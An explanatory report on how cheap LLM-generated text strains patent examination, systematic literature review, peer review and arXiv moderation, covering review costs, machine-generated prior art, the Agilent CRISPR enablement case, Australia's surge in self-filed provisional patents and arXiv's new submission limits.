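# How machine-generated text affects patent examination, literature review and peer review

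## The expert record and the cost of checking it

The expert record is the body of patents, journal papers, preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review), literature reviews and reference lists that specialists consult when they judge a new claim. Three groups do much of this judging. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, literature reviewers determine what the existing studies of a question collectively show, and peer reviewers advise journals and conferences on which papers to publish. All three work mainly by reading new texts and comparing them with older ones, and their decisions shape the record that later readers consult.

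Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to write replies to prompts, have made it easy to add to that record. Some of the new text is AI-generated (written entirely by an LLM), and some is AI-assisted (written by a person with an LLM's help). *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's count of economics papers with at least one passage that a detector classes as AI-written. By his count, the share rose from almost zero in 2022 to roughly a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers and nearly half of the economics papers on arXiv, a large preprint server. A single flagged passage is enough for a paper to be counted, and it is not evidence that the paper is wrong. Much AI-written text is sound, and people wrote many flawed papers before LLMs existed.

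### What the three experts do with text

A patent examiner starts from an application's claims, which define how much the patent would cover, and searches the prior art, which is everything that was public before the filing date. Under US law, the invention must be of a kind that patents can cover, new, and not obvious, and the application must describe it clearly. Novelty is the closest of these to a plain matter of fact, since an earlier document either describes the invention or does not. Obviousness takes more judgement, because the examiner must decide whether the step from the prior art to the invention would have been obvious to a "skilled person", a hypothetical ordinary practitioner of the field. The description must also teach a skilled person to make and use the invention, a requirement lawyers call enablement.

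Examiners also use judgement when they search. In its *General Search Guidelines*, the US Patent and Trademark Office tells them to choose a field of search, then the tools, then a strategy for each tool. A search counts as thorough when the examiner has identified the areas most likely to hold relevant prior art, and examiners are not expected to read everything.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025) that examiners get an average of about 20 hours per application, and the search can take about half of that. In most of GAO's six focus groups, examiners said they often do not complete a thorough search because they lack time. They also have more patents to search, since the patent office had issued just under 9 million by the start of 2015 and more than 12 million by 2024. Once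 granted, a patent can keep competitors from using the technology for up to 20 years, and it becomes prior art against later applications. In the office's own data for fiscal year 2023, 84% of patents met all four legal requirements, so examination was letting mistakes through under ordinary conditions.

Someone writing a literature review reads to find out what a whole body of work shows. In a traditional review, the author picks the studies that seem to matter, while a systematic review follows a protocol fixed in advance. Its authors state the question, list the databases and search terms, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining studies in full, extract the results and combine them, often as a weighted average. They still have to decide whether two trials measured the same thing, and how far to trust a study that reports its methods badly. Under the protocol, they can't leave out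 results they dislike, and they must include any study that meets the criteria on paper, even if they have never heard of its authors. Doctors and officials who write guidelines then rely on the review, and many of its readers will never open the underlying studies.

Peer review begins with an editor, who may reject a manuscript without sending it out (a desk rejection). Otherwise, usually two or more researchers read it, comment on it and recommend acceptance or rejection. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), the computer scientist Jiaqi Ma writes that reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. Judging its validity, whether the evidence and methods support the claims, takes much longer because reviewers have to follow all of the reasoning and recover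 assumptions that the author never wrote down. Even then, they seldom rerun an experiment and take the data largely on trust. Researchers who later cite the paper take the reviewers' work on trust in turn, as do patent examiners and people who write systematic reviews, since both search the journals.

The best-known estimate is that a peer review takes about six hours. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, based that figure on surveys in which reviewers reported their own hours: an average of 8.5 in 2008, an average of 6 in 2009 and a median of 5 in 2016. At six hours each, the roughly 21.8 million reviews in 2020 would have taken about 130 million hours. Self-reported hours are weak evidence, however, and the surveys all predate LLMs.

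### Minutes to write, hours to check

LLMs can now write a paper much faster than reviewers can check it. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that turns a short summary of an idea and a log of experimental results into a formatted conference paper. The system searches the literature, checks in a database that each reference exists, draws the figures and revises its own draft. It took an average of 39.6 minutes per paper on a sample of ten. A single LLM prompt took 3.3 minutes but produced a poorer paper with far fewer citations. Two reviewers working six hours each would spend 12 hours on either paper, about 18 times the Google system's average writing time.

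That ratio overstates the problem for honest work. The system writes up research but does not do it, so if a team has spent a year on its experiments, saving a few weeks on the draft hardly changes the balance of effort between authors and reviewers. The ratio matters for papers with little or no research behind them, because their authors no longer have to spend days or weeks producing something that looks like a paper.

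Ma argues that the effort of writing a paper served as a rough filter, because a plausible one took expertise and time. Journals, conferences and preprint servers came to depend on this filter without anyone having planned it. LLMs have reduced the effort of writing far more than the effort of checking. Ma adds that an author writes a paper once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the argument. This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but its reasoning fits the figures above.

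Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI will make checking easy too. People who want to exploit the system can keep using careless tools however good the best ones become, and a better checker still has to work through papers one at a time. The second reason seems weaker, because a generator also works through papers one at a time, and a checker could in principle be just as fast. Checkers already are in parts of mathematics, where an author can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean and have a program check every step. Most fields have nothing comparable. For example, no program can confirm from the text alone that a laboratory ran the trial it reports.

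Machine-generated text also makes the quick look that comes before a full check less reliable. An editor with forty manuscripts cannot read them all closely, and so judges them partly by whether the prose is clear, the format is right, and the references look like those of someone who knows the field. These features were useful, though never proof that a paper was sound, because they took effort and some training, and people who had put in that effort were more likely to have done the research properly. Relying on them was unfair to good researchers who wrote poor English, and those researchers have gained from LLMs. But an LLM gives the same polish to everyone. When eleven AI researchers compared machine-written introductions and literature sections with those of the original human papers, Song and colleagues report, the machine's version won or tied 43% of the time. The originals were still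 better on overall quality, which takes longer to judge.

If a quick look sorts submissions less reliably, more of them will need full review. Aczel and colleagues estimate, in figures they call speculative, that of every 100 submissions, a journal rejects 45 without review, rejects 25 after review and accepts 30. On their assumptions about rounds of review, the 55 that go out need 140 reviews. If editors could no longer pick out the other 45 at a glance and sent each to two reviewers, the journal would need 90 more reviews, an increase of 64%, even with no rise in submissions.

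Journals are also receiving more papers. On December 1, 2026, the data scientist Stephen Turner published a letter from a journal that had rejected his manuscript without review (Turner, 2026, *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*). The editors wrote that submissions had risen dramatically over a few months and that their reviewing capacity had not kept pace. The editors did not mention AI, and the increase may have other causes. Their letter does show that when reviewers are short of time, editors may reject a paper without anyone having judged it.

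### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps separate the harm caused by a change in submissions from the harm caused by tired reviewers. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and its reviewers accept 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. The proceedings then contain 270 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so about 21% are unsound.

Now suppose that writing a paper takes much less effort and 3,000 papers arrive, of which 400 are sound. Reviewers who are as accurate as before would accept 360 sound papers and 260 unsound ones, so the unsound share of accepted papers would double to 42%. To bring it back to 21% while still accepting 90% of the sound papers, they would have to accept fewer than 4% of the unsound ones.

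Reviewers are unlikely to manage that, because they also have less time per paper. With two reviews per paper at six hours each, the first batch took 12,000 hours. If the conference can't find more hours, each review of the larger batch gets two hours. Suppose haste makes reviewers less accurate, so that they accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. The proceedings will then hold 320 sound papers and 520 unsound ones, so 62% of the published papers will be unsound. The size of this drop in accuracy is a guess. Researchers have built formal models of reviewing under load to study it.

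| Invented case | Submissions (sound) | Share of sound / unsound papers accepted | Papers accepted | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 (300) | 90% / 10% | 340 | 70 (21%) |
| Haste alone | 1,000 (300) | 80% / 20% | 380 | 140 (37%) |
| Worse mix alone | 3,000 (400) | 90% / 10% | 620 | 260 (42%) |
| Both | 3,000 (400) | 80% / 20% | 840 | 520 (62%) |

The two harms are separate, and they multiply. Counting unsound papers per sound one makes this easy to see:

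unsound per sound paper accepted = (unsound ÷ sound submissions) × (share of unsound accepted ÷ share of sound accepted)

The worse mix changes only the first bracket and multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound papers by about 2.8, while haste changes only the second and multiplies the ratio by 2.25. Together they raise it from about one unsound paper for every four sound ones in the proceedings to about five for every three.

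Still, the last case has 50 more sound papers than the first, along with 450 more unsound ones. A reader who could tell them apart without effort would benefit, but most readers consult the proceedings because they rely on the conference to do that for them, and they are worse off.

### Three kinds of defence

Institutions have tried defences of three kinds.

- An origin check is a test of who or what wrote a text, such as a detector, a watermark or a rule that authors must disclose their use of AI.
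- A validity check is a test of whether the text is right, such as refereeing, looking up the references or running a formal proof through a program.
- An entry limit restricts who may submit, what kind of text, or how much; arXiv, where submissions have doubled in two years, now limits their rate, as Gault (2026) reported.

In the hypothetical conference, a better validity check would improve the two acceptance rates. An entry limit would reduce the number of papers and save reviewers some time. An origin check would raise the share of sound papers only to the extent that AI-written papers are more often unsound than the rest, and rejecting papers for being AI-written would also exclude the sound ones among them.

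Origin checks have worked well once, against a much cruder program. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, which uses a hand-written set of grammar rules to assemble random computer-science papers with graphs and citations. They wrote it for amusement and suggested sending its papers to conferences with suspiciously low standards, according to their project page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*. They sent two papers to one such conference, which accepted one without review and rejected the other, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. Other people then began using the program, for reasons that remain unclear. By February 2014 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 SCIgen papers in the proceedings of over 30 conferences, according to a *Nature* report reprinted in Scientific American as *Publishers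 Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. The engineering society IEEE had published more than 100 of them and Springer had published 16. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had gone through peer review. IEEE removed its papers without leaving an explanation on their web pages. Springer first planned to do much the same, but it then marked its 16 as retractions so that a notice would stay in their place, and enlisted Labbé to help build a detection system, as the company explained in *Update on SCIgen-generated papers in conference proceedings* (2014).

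Labbé found the papers by searching for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary. Identifying their origin also showed that they were invalid, because everything SCIgen writes is nonsense. An LLM can write a correct paper or a wrong one in the same style, so knowing that it wrote a paper is much less help in judging whether the paper is correct. Even with SCIgen, finding the papers did not get them out of the record. A later screening by Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 of them from 19 publishers. The publishers had retracted 12 and quietly removed 34, but were still distributing the other 197, and in some cases selling them, without warning readers.

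## Patent examination: machine-generated prior art and AI-drafted applications

Machine-generated text can affect patent examination as published prior art, which may block other people's patents, or as applications that examiners may have to judge. Lawyers have worried about the prior art since at least 2015, but nobody has documented a patent lost because of it. AI-drafted applications drew less attention until 2025, when the number of applications Australians filed without an attorney nearly tripled, probably because of AI.

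### How one publication can defeat a claim

A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and the claim is new only if no single earlier document discloses all of them together. The patent litigator Jacob Schneider gives the example of a claim to a hybrid car with a continuously variable transmission in *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (2022). If one document published before the filing date describes such a car, the claim fails, even if the applicant never saw the document. Lawyers say the document "anticipates" the claim.

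A patent is still at risk after the office grants it. A company sued for infringement will usually look for an earlier document that the examiner missed. It can search for text that matches the finished claim, and it can spend far more on the search than an examiner who has 20 hours for the whole application.

In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben began generating text in bulk to serve as prior art. His website, All Prior Art, describes a program that recombines text from the entire database of US patents and published applications and publishes the results, so that nobody can patent the ideas in them. Reben wants to make ideas common property, push for change in the patent system and get ahead of patent trolls, firms that hold patents mainly to sue. He concedes that most of the output is nonsense, but generating millions of texts costs almost nothing, and he expects the volume to raise the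 odds that some are valid prior art.

The program is much cruder than an LLM. In *Computer Generated Prior Art*, the law firm Nutter put its speed at about 36,000 ideas a minute. Schneider reports that it had published more than 570 million texts by March 2022, about eleven days' output at that speed. One text he reprints begins with a wearable device whose battery sits in a detachable strap, moves on to a test device with an addressable memory, then to a treatment for soil pests, and ends with instructions for crimping a battery case.

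A newer project, All the Patents, proposes to use an LLM to group existing patent claims by meaning and then publish every possible combination. Taking just one claim from each of the 12 million US patents gives about 72 trillion pairs.

### Would a generated text count as prior art?

Under US law, as the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) summarised it in *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a text can show that a patent claim lacks novelty only if it is publicly accessible, discloses every element of the claim and enables a skilled person to make and use what it describes.

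A document is publicly accessible if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could find it with reasonable diligence. Reben's texts are on the open web, and Schneider sees no reason why they would not count as available to the public. It is less clear that anyone could find a particular one. The title of Schneider's sample consists of letters and a computer timestamp for April 20, 2016. It does not mention batteries or straps, so a reader could find the passage only by searching the full text. Courts do accept fairly obscure documents. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld a finding that the user guide for a web security system was publicly accessible, according to Law360's *Federal Circuit Agrees With PTAB* (2026). But people who work in web security have a reason to look for such a guide, whereas hardly anyone would search through half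 a billion scrambled paragraphs.

An examiner might not find such a text. In NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits?* (2016), Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said he doubted that Reben's project would help, because examiners tend to search narrow areas such as technical journals. If he was right, the texts are more likely to matter in a lawsuit, after an inventor has built a business on the patent.

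The requirement that one document disclose every element is much harder for random text to meet. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that technology has a vocabulary of 10,000 elements and that each generated text mentions ten of them at random.

| Elements in the claim | Possible combinations | Combinations in one text | Coverage by 570 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50 million | 45 | each one about 500 times |
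| 5 | about 8 × 10¹⁷ | 252 | about one in 6 million |

A claim that only combines two known things would be at risk, though an examiner might well have rejected it as obvious anyway. A claim with five elements would almost always be safe. Even these figures overstate how often generated text would anticipate a claim, because the document must also arrange the elements as the claim does. For example, a paragraph that mentions a battery strap and a soil treatment does not disclose a strap that treats soil.

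An LLM can start from a real technical problem and write out the likely next steps in coherent prose, so each text is far more likely than a random combination of elements to match something a person later tries to patent. Chemistry is even more exposed to machine-generated prior art, because one name or formula can disclose a compound, and a program can generate millions of them.

An examiner who cites a document does not have to show that it is enabling, meaning that it teaches a skilled reader to make what it describes. The patent office presumes that it is, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. The law professor Dennis Crouch traced the rule's growth in 2024. It first applied to granted patents, which made sense because an examiner had already checked them for enablement. Courts extended it to material that a patent describes but does not claim, and in 2012 the Federal Circuit extended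 it to publications of every kind. In Crouch's example, a conference paper sketches a gearbox without gear ratios or materials, and an examiner may still treat it as if it taught an engineer to build the gearbox.

The presumption that prior art is enabling has little to support it when no person has read the text. Crouch cites a 2015 article by Ben Hattenbach and Joshua Glucoft, who warned against extending the presumption automatically to machine-generated disclosures. Crouch explains that an ordinary publication is trusted because its author presumably meant to describe something that works, but texts that a program publishes by the million have no such author. The applicant still has to prove that the text is not enabling, perhaps with laboratory experiments, even though the text cost a fraction of a cent to generate. Such arguments have seldom succeeded in recent years, according to White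 & Case's *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute*.

An applicant who shows that the device described in a generated text does not work may still lose the claim. Under the USPTO's examination manual, such a document is still prior art for everything it teaches, and an examiner may use it to show obviousness. Suppose a generated text proposes storing an electric car's battery in its seats but describes a mechanism that could never work. The text could not anticipate a claim to a working version, but an examiner could cite it as the source of the idea and add a second document that supplies a working mechanism. The examiner would have to explain why a skilled person could reasonably have expected the combination to succeed. That is difficult to do from one of Reben's jumbled paragraphs, but would be easier from fluent LLM text that gives a reason for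 the combination.

### The 2024 request for comments

The USPTO had known about the possibility for some years. When it asked about AI and patents in 2019, most respondents saw no prior art problems unique to AI, although a few mentioned a proliferation of AI-generated disclosures. By April 2024 the office thought the matter serious enough to ask about directly. It put fifteen questions to the public, with replies due by July 29. The first five concern prior art:

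1. Does the statute on novelty require that a person wrote or published a disclosure?
2. Which AI-generated disclosures matter to patentability, and how do they reach the public, or how should they?
3. If a party submits a document that it knows to be AI-generated, should it tell the office, and does it have any duty to find out?
4. Should examiners treat AI-generated disclosures differently, for example according to how much a person contributed, or because the text may contain invented facts?
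5. At what volume would AI-generated prior art become an undue barrier to patents, or make prior art too hard to find?

The office took no position, but it pointed out that patent law assumes the skilled person knows all the relevant art, and that this assumption becomes harder to defend when much of that art is text no human has reviewed.

In *Comments submitted to the USPTO over AI impacts on prior art*, Unified Patents, a company that challenges patents it considers weak, warned of unscrupulous actors creating AI "data dumps". It suggested they might even file applications in bulk at the USPTO to build thickets of overlapping patents. Agilent (2025), a laboratory equipment company, quoted several other replies in a petition asking the Supreme Court to abolish the presumption of enablement for challenges to granted patents. The drug company Novartis wrote that speculative or inoperable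 material, such as long machine-made lists of theoretical compounds, should not invalidate patents. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried about the burden on applicants who have to disprove large numbers of references. IBM wanted examiners to stop presuming that publications are enabling, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Agilent called the response uniform, but it was quoting the replies that helped its case.

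The replies propose two remedies. One is an origin check, which would give AI-generated text less weight or none. But nothing reliably identifies such text, and if the law ignored a sound disclosure because a machine wrote it, someone could patent an idea that the public could already read and use. IBM's proposal is closer to the second remedy, a validity check, because it would require the examiner to give some reason to believe that what the document describes works. That would take examiners more time, but it would apply equally to careless human authors. Human authors already cause some of the trouble. Crouch cites Lidiya Mishchenko, who argued in 2022 that unexamined patent applications crowd the record and cause search errors.

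Other scholars have proposed intermediate positions. Lucas Yordy suggested in 2021 that a text should count as prior art only if it has added to public knowledge and somebody has evaluated it. Hattenbach and Glucoft would weigh quality and accessibility together, so that a small set of good machine-written variations could count but a huge set of mostly useless ones would not. Crouch is not troubled by AI authorship where the work advances the field, but he worries about the volume of senseless text and wanted to see empirical evidence of how serious the problem is.

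### An untested application defeats two patents

The Federal Circuit has since decided a case that shows how the presumption works, although it did not involve AI. Agilent held two patents on the gene-editing system CRISPR, in which a guide RNA leads a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. Cells tend to destroy guide RNA, and the patents covered protective chemical changes near the ends of the molecule. The claims also required that the altered guide RNA still function.

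A competitor, Synthego, challenged the patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the USPTO. It relied on an earlier application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had published and later abandoned. That document proposed many kinds of chemical change at many positions, giving more than a quadrillion quadrillion combinations. According to Agilent, the only test it reported was of a guide made from DNA, and that test failed. Synthego worked backwards from Agilent's claims and found four matching sequences in the document. Pioneer Hi-Bred had tested none of them, and Agilent argued that its own data showed two of them did not work.

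The board ruled against Agilent, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in June 2025. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025) explains why the court rejected Agilent's comparison to *Amgen v. Sanofi*, in which the Supreme Court struck down patents whose owner had not taught others to make everything it claimed. A patent must enable the full range of what it claims because it keeps other people out of that whole range, but an earlier document needs to enable only one example within the range to defeat the claim. Patently-O argues that the ruling supports the scenario of a flood of AI-generated prior art, because the court's reasoning does not depend on a human having written the speculative text.

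Agilent's petition described that scenario. An AI tool could list every compound that chemists can make and label each one a cure for cancer. If a company later spent years proving that one of them did cure cancer, the list could already have made that compound unpatentable.

Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) gives reasons to read the ruling more narrowly. Chemists had used these modifications on other RNA for decades, and the methods were standard enough that Agilent's scientists could make a guide in about a day. They tested roughly 250 guides, and only seven failed to cut DNA. The board cited these facts when it found that a skilled person could have followed Pioneer Hi-Bred's proposals without undue experimentation. In a less predictable field, a patent owner would have better evidence that a skilled person could not have worked from an untested list.

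On these facts, the ruling makes machine-generated lists most dangerous where making the next variant is routine. It also means that inventors' success can count against them. Agilent's good results helped convince the board that the earlier, untested proposals would have worked, and Agilent complains of this in its *Reply Brief* (2026). Later experiments by someone else could similarly help show that machine-generated proposals would have worked.

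The Supreme Court showed some interest by asking Synthego for a response, according to Patently-O's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025). Synthego answered that the worries about AI were speculative and that the court should wait for a case that involved AI. Agilent replied that the rule was already harming patent owners and that AI only made the issue more important. The court declined to hear the case, as Synthego (2026) announced on April 1. The denial leaves the Federal Circuit's ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

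### What has changed since 2024

No known USPTO guidance answers the five questions. In November 2025 the office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions, but the new guidance covers who counts as the inventor. Existing rules partly cover the third question, because applicants must disclose information that matters to whether they deserve a patent. The lawyer Lana Akopyan writes in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (2026) that an exchange with an AI system can trigger this duty because of what the applicant learned from it, not because AI was involved.

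There is no known European Patent Office rule specific to AI-generated prior art. The European Patent Convention defines prior art as everything made available to the public before the filing date, without mentioning authorship.

There is also no documented case in which an examiner or court rejected a claim because of a text known to be AI-generated. Schneider found in 2022 that no federal opinion on prior art had cited Reben's project or its sister site, All the Claims, after six years of operation. Agilent had good reason to cite a real example in 2025 but offered a hypothetical one. This is fairly good evidence that mass-produced texts have not yet had much legal effect, but weaker evidence about AI-assisted writing in general. Examiners cite journal articles and preprints, many of which now contain AI-written passages, and they do not record who or what wrote them. Some rejections probably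 already rest on such papers, and those rejections may be sound if the papers are correct.

### The Australian surge in applications

Reben's website also mentions a more direct way to burden the system, flooding the patent office with applications. He saw the fees as the obstacle, but in Australia a provisional application costs A$100, and in 2025 applicants began filing them in large numbers.

In *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), on his Australian patent blog Patentology, Mark Summerfield counted provisional applications for the first ten months of each year.

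| Provisional applications, January to October | Average, 2020–2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by the applicants themselves | 934 | 993 | 2,563 |
| Filed through a patent attorney or firm | 2,496 | 2,456 | 2,416 |

Applicants filed more provisional applications themselves than attorneys filed for them, for the first time in the three decades that Summerfield checked. Most of the new filers had not appeared on any application since 2010. One person filed 48 provisionals, and many of the most frequent filers covered an odd mix of subjects, sometimes combining AI, quantum technology and energy in one application.

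Largely self-filed provisionals were up 193% for the full year, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026). The year's largest filer was a company registered on December 12. It filed 158 provisionals before the year ended, all naming the same inventor. In New Zealand, provisionals rose from 416 to 745.

Summerfield says generative AI is the only plausible explanation he can think of for the jump in self-filed applications. The pattern fits, because self-filing had been steady for years and the jump came only among people who would otherwise have had to write the application themselves, while attorneys' filings barely changed. But the evidence is indirect. Provisional applications are not public when they are filed, so Summerfield could see titles and names but not the texts. He could not find any recently published full application that looked AI-drafted.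 AI also does not explain why the jump came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, although the tools had improved a good deal by then.

IP Australia, the government patent office, gives a more cautious account in *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026). It reports 6,867 provisional applications in 2025, up 58% from 4,343 the year before. People without an attorney made up 52% of applicants, up from 27%, and first-time filers made up 63%, up from about 42% in earlier years. IP Australia calls the pattern "consistent with" cheaper and faster drafting by digital tools, including AI. It sees a benefit in small inventors entering the system, but also a risk of speculative filings and poor disclosure. According to Mondaq's *IP Australia 2026 Intellectual Property Report*, the 2025 total was the highest since 2008 but still more than 6% below the 2005 level.

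Examiners do not examine provisional applications. A provisional gives the applicant twelve months to file a complete application, and it sets a priority date, which determines which earlier documents count as prior art. Only a complete application can lead to a patent. Summerfield found in 2017 that more than 90% of self-filed provisionals had not led to a complete application. If that held for the 2,563 he counted in 2025, about 250 would become complete applications, less than 1% of the roughly 30,000 that Australia receives in a year. If all 2,563 did, the increase would be about 8%. Most of these texts will probably also stay out of the prior art, because the patent office does not publish abandoned provisionals.

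The old rate may not hold, because if AI made the first application easy to write, it will also make the next one easier. Summerfield has heard of attorneys getting enquiries from such applicants about what to do next. Self-filed complete applications rose from 373 to 559 over the same ten months, though they were still under 3% of the total. The latest official figures cover 2025, and people who filed that year had until sometime in 2026 to follow up, so the share who did is not yet known.

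Summerfield expects applicants who do go ahead to have trouble. In his view, an LLM used by a non-expert writes a plausible claim but leaves out the practical detail a skilled person would need to carry out the invention, and the applicant cannot add that detail later without losing the original filing date. An examiner would then face a polished but incomplete document, and perhaps AI-written replies that the applicant does not understand. Professionals can run into trouble too, and one US patent attorney has already faced discipline over invented citations.

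Much of this depends on who is using the tool. Summerfield himself thinks an experienced drafter can use an LLM well. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted applications to ones written by humans, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Better drafts would be easier to examine individually, but they would also let large companies file many more applications. Summerfield points to Japan, where SoftBank has reportedly raised its filings to about five times those of Canon, the next largest applicant, probably with help from AI. He thinks expert applicants filing on this scale could strain patent offices more than amateurs do, because they can pay the fees and are much less likely to give up after a year.

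### The United States: a shrinking backlog and tired examiners

The USPTO's published totals show no surge to match Summerfield's guess that the office was receiving tens of thousands of poor AI-written applications. Its director, John Squires, told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, up 2%, or some 9,000, from the year before. This total doesn't measure how many applicants used AI, and a rise like Australia's could be hidden among US provisional applications, which also go unexamined.

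The queue of unexamined patent applications peaked at almost 838,000 in January 2025. It had fallen to 776,995 by April 6, 2026, when USPTO (2026) announced that examiners' first decisions were outnumbering new applications for the first time in nearly a decade. By August it was about 756,000. If AI-written applications had been overwhelming the office, the queue would have been growing.

The average wait for a final decision nevertheless rose from 26.2 months in January 2025 to 27.9 in February 2026. Squires attributed this to a drive to clear the oldest applications first, which temporarily raises the average, and he aimed to keep it below 28.1 months for the rest of the fiscal year. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that by August the wait had risen 11% since January 2025, which would be about 29 months if GAO used the same measure.

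GAO also found that the USPTO had reduced the queue by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting back their training and expanding the use of AI search tools. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and was still 7.6% in August 2026. GAO calculates that unless fewer examiners leave, the office is unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031. The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that the heavier workload could keep driving examiners out and make examination worse. The USPTO says it has exceeded all its quality targets for the fiscal year.

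These pressures come mainly from management and staffing decisions, and the GAO does not attribute them to AI-written applications. But they could make it harder for the office to cope if such applications arrived, since new examiners take time to learn a field and now get less training.

The USPTO has one modest defence against mass filing, the Patent Fraud Mitigation Unit it set up in 2025. The unit's duties include dealing with people who file large numbers of applications without paying the fees or intending to pursue a patent, but it would not stop a company that pays.

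### AI search tools for examiners

Patent offices can also use AI to speed up their own work. The USPTO gave examiners the tools More Like This Document in 2021 and Similarity Search in 2022. Similarity Search compares an application's description with other patent documents, so it can find a related invention described in different words. Since July 2025, examiners have had to use the AI search tools on every application. Squires credits AI with helping examiners cite more foreign documents, which they might otherwise miss.

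Some users are less impressed. In October 2025 the USPTO started the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot (ASAP!), which sends applicants up to ten ranked documents before an examiner starts work, so that those who see a serious obstacle can amend their claims early or give up. The pilot had room for 3,200 applications, but by mid-April 2026 only 169 applicants had asked to join, even though the office had waived the $450 fee in March, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. An attorney who took part commented on the site that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and the other seven were far off the mark. Another commenter said that examiners had repeatedly told management that the AI search was ineffective. These are remarks from readers of a trade website, and one bad list is weak evidence of how the tool performs on average. The USPTO could settle the matter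 by publishing how often the tool finds the documents on which examiners eventually rely.

Even with a good search tool, the examiner still has to judge novelty and obviousness. The ASAP! tool searches only US and foreign patent documents, so it would find neither Reben's website nor an AI-written preprint. If the office widened the search to the open web, examiners would find more real prior art but also have to deal with more machine-generated text. Under the present rules, they could cite that text without showing that what it describes works.

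The office also plans to give examiners AI agents. Barry Schindler, its acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that this could shorten the review process to one year, which is less than half the current wait. His reason was that examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

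## arXiv: limits on what authors may submit and how often

arXiv charges authors nothing and tries to post papers quickly, so it has little to deter bulk submissions, whereas a patent office can slow mass filing with fees and long examinations. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv restricted the kinds of computer-science paper it accepts, tightened entry for new authors, began suspending people who submitted unchecked LLM output, and capped how many papers a person may submit each month. Submissions kept rising and reached a new record in the cap's first month.

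### What the moderators check

arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, as the science journalist Elise Cutts reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026). They are specialists with the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate, and they look at each paper before arXiv makes it public. They decide whether it is original research that would interest people in the field, and they may move it to a different subject category. They can decline a course project, a research proposal, or a paper that contains plagiarised text or seriously misrepresents its data. They also expect a professional tone and carefully prepared references.

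arXiv moderators do not peer review papers. arXiv does not ask them to follow a proof line by line or repeat an analysis, and they send authors no comments. A paper on arXiv has passed as research, but readers still have to check for themselves whether its results are right. Like editors who give a submission a quick look, moderators can be misled by machine-generated text, because an LLM can supply the tone and format they expect. arXiv treats every paper it has announced as a permanent part of the record, including any that moderators accepted by mistake.

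### How many papers arrive

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The September figures come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the cap, and the 2022 figure comes from Cutts. Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and by about 40% a year after that. Submissions in September 2026 averaged about 135 per moderator and generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

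Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled, according to the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026). But cs.AI does not represent the whole field well. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham reports in his newsletter paulgp that the number of machine-learning papers grew 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026, or about 39% over each two-year period. The two figures cover different categories and perhaps different months, and some authors may have started filing papers under cs.AI that they would once have filed elsewhere.

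arXiv gives AI part of the credit for the growth, since it makes some kinds of research faster, and its policy allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Gault quotes its complaint that many recent submissions nevertheless fall short of its standards. Some are thin papers on very narrow questions, and some are "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Others are dense AI-written texts. A demonstration that *Nature* reported in February 2026 suggests how little effort the worst of these may take. Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction, used an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never run, and had a paper in 54 seconds, as the Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) recounts.

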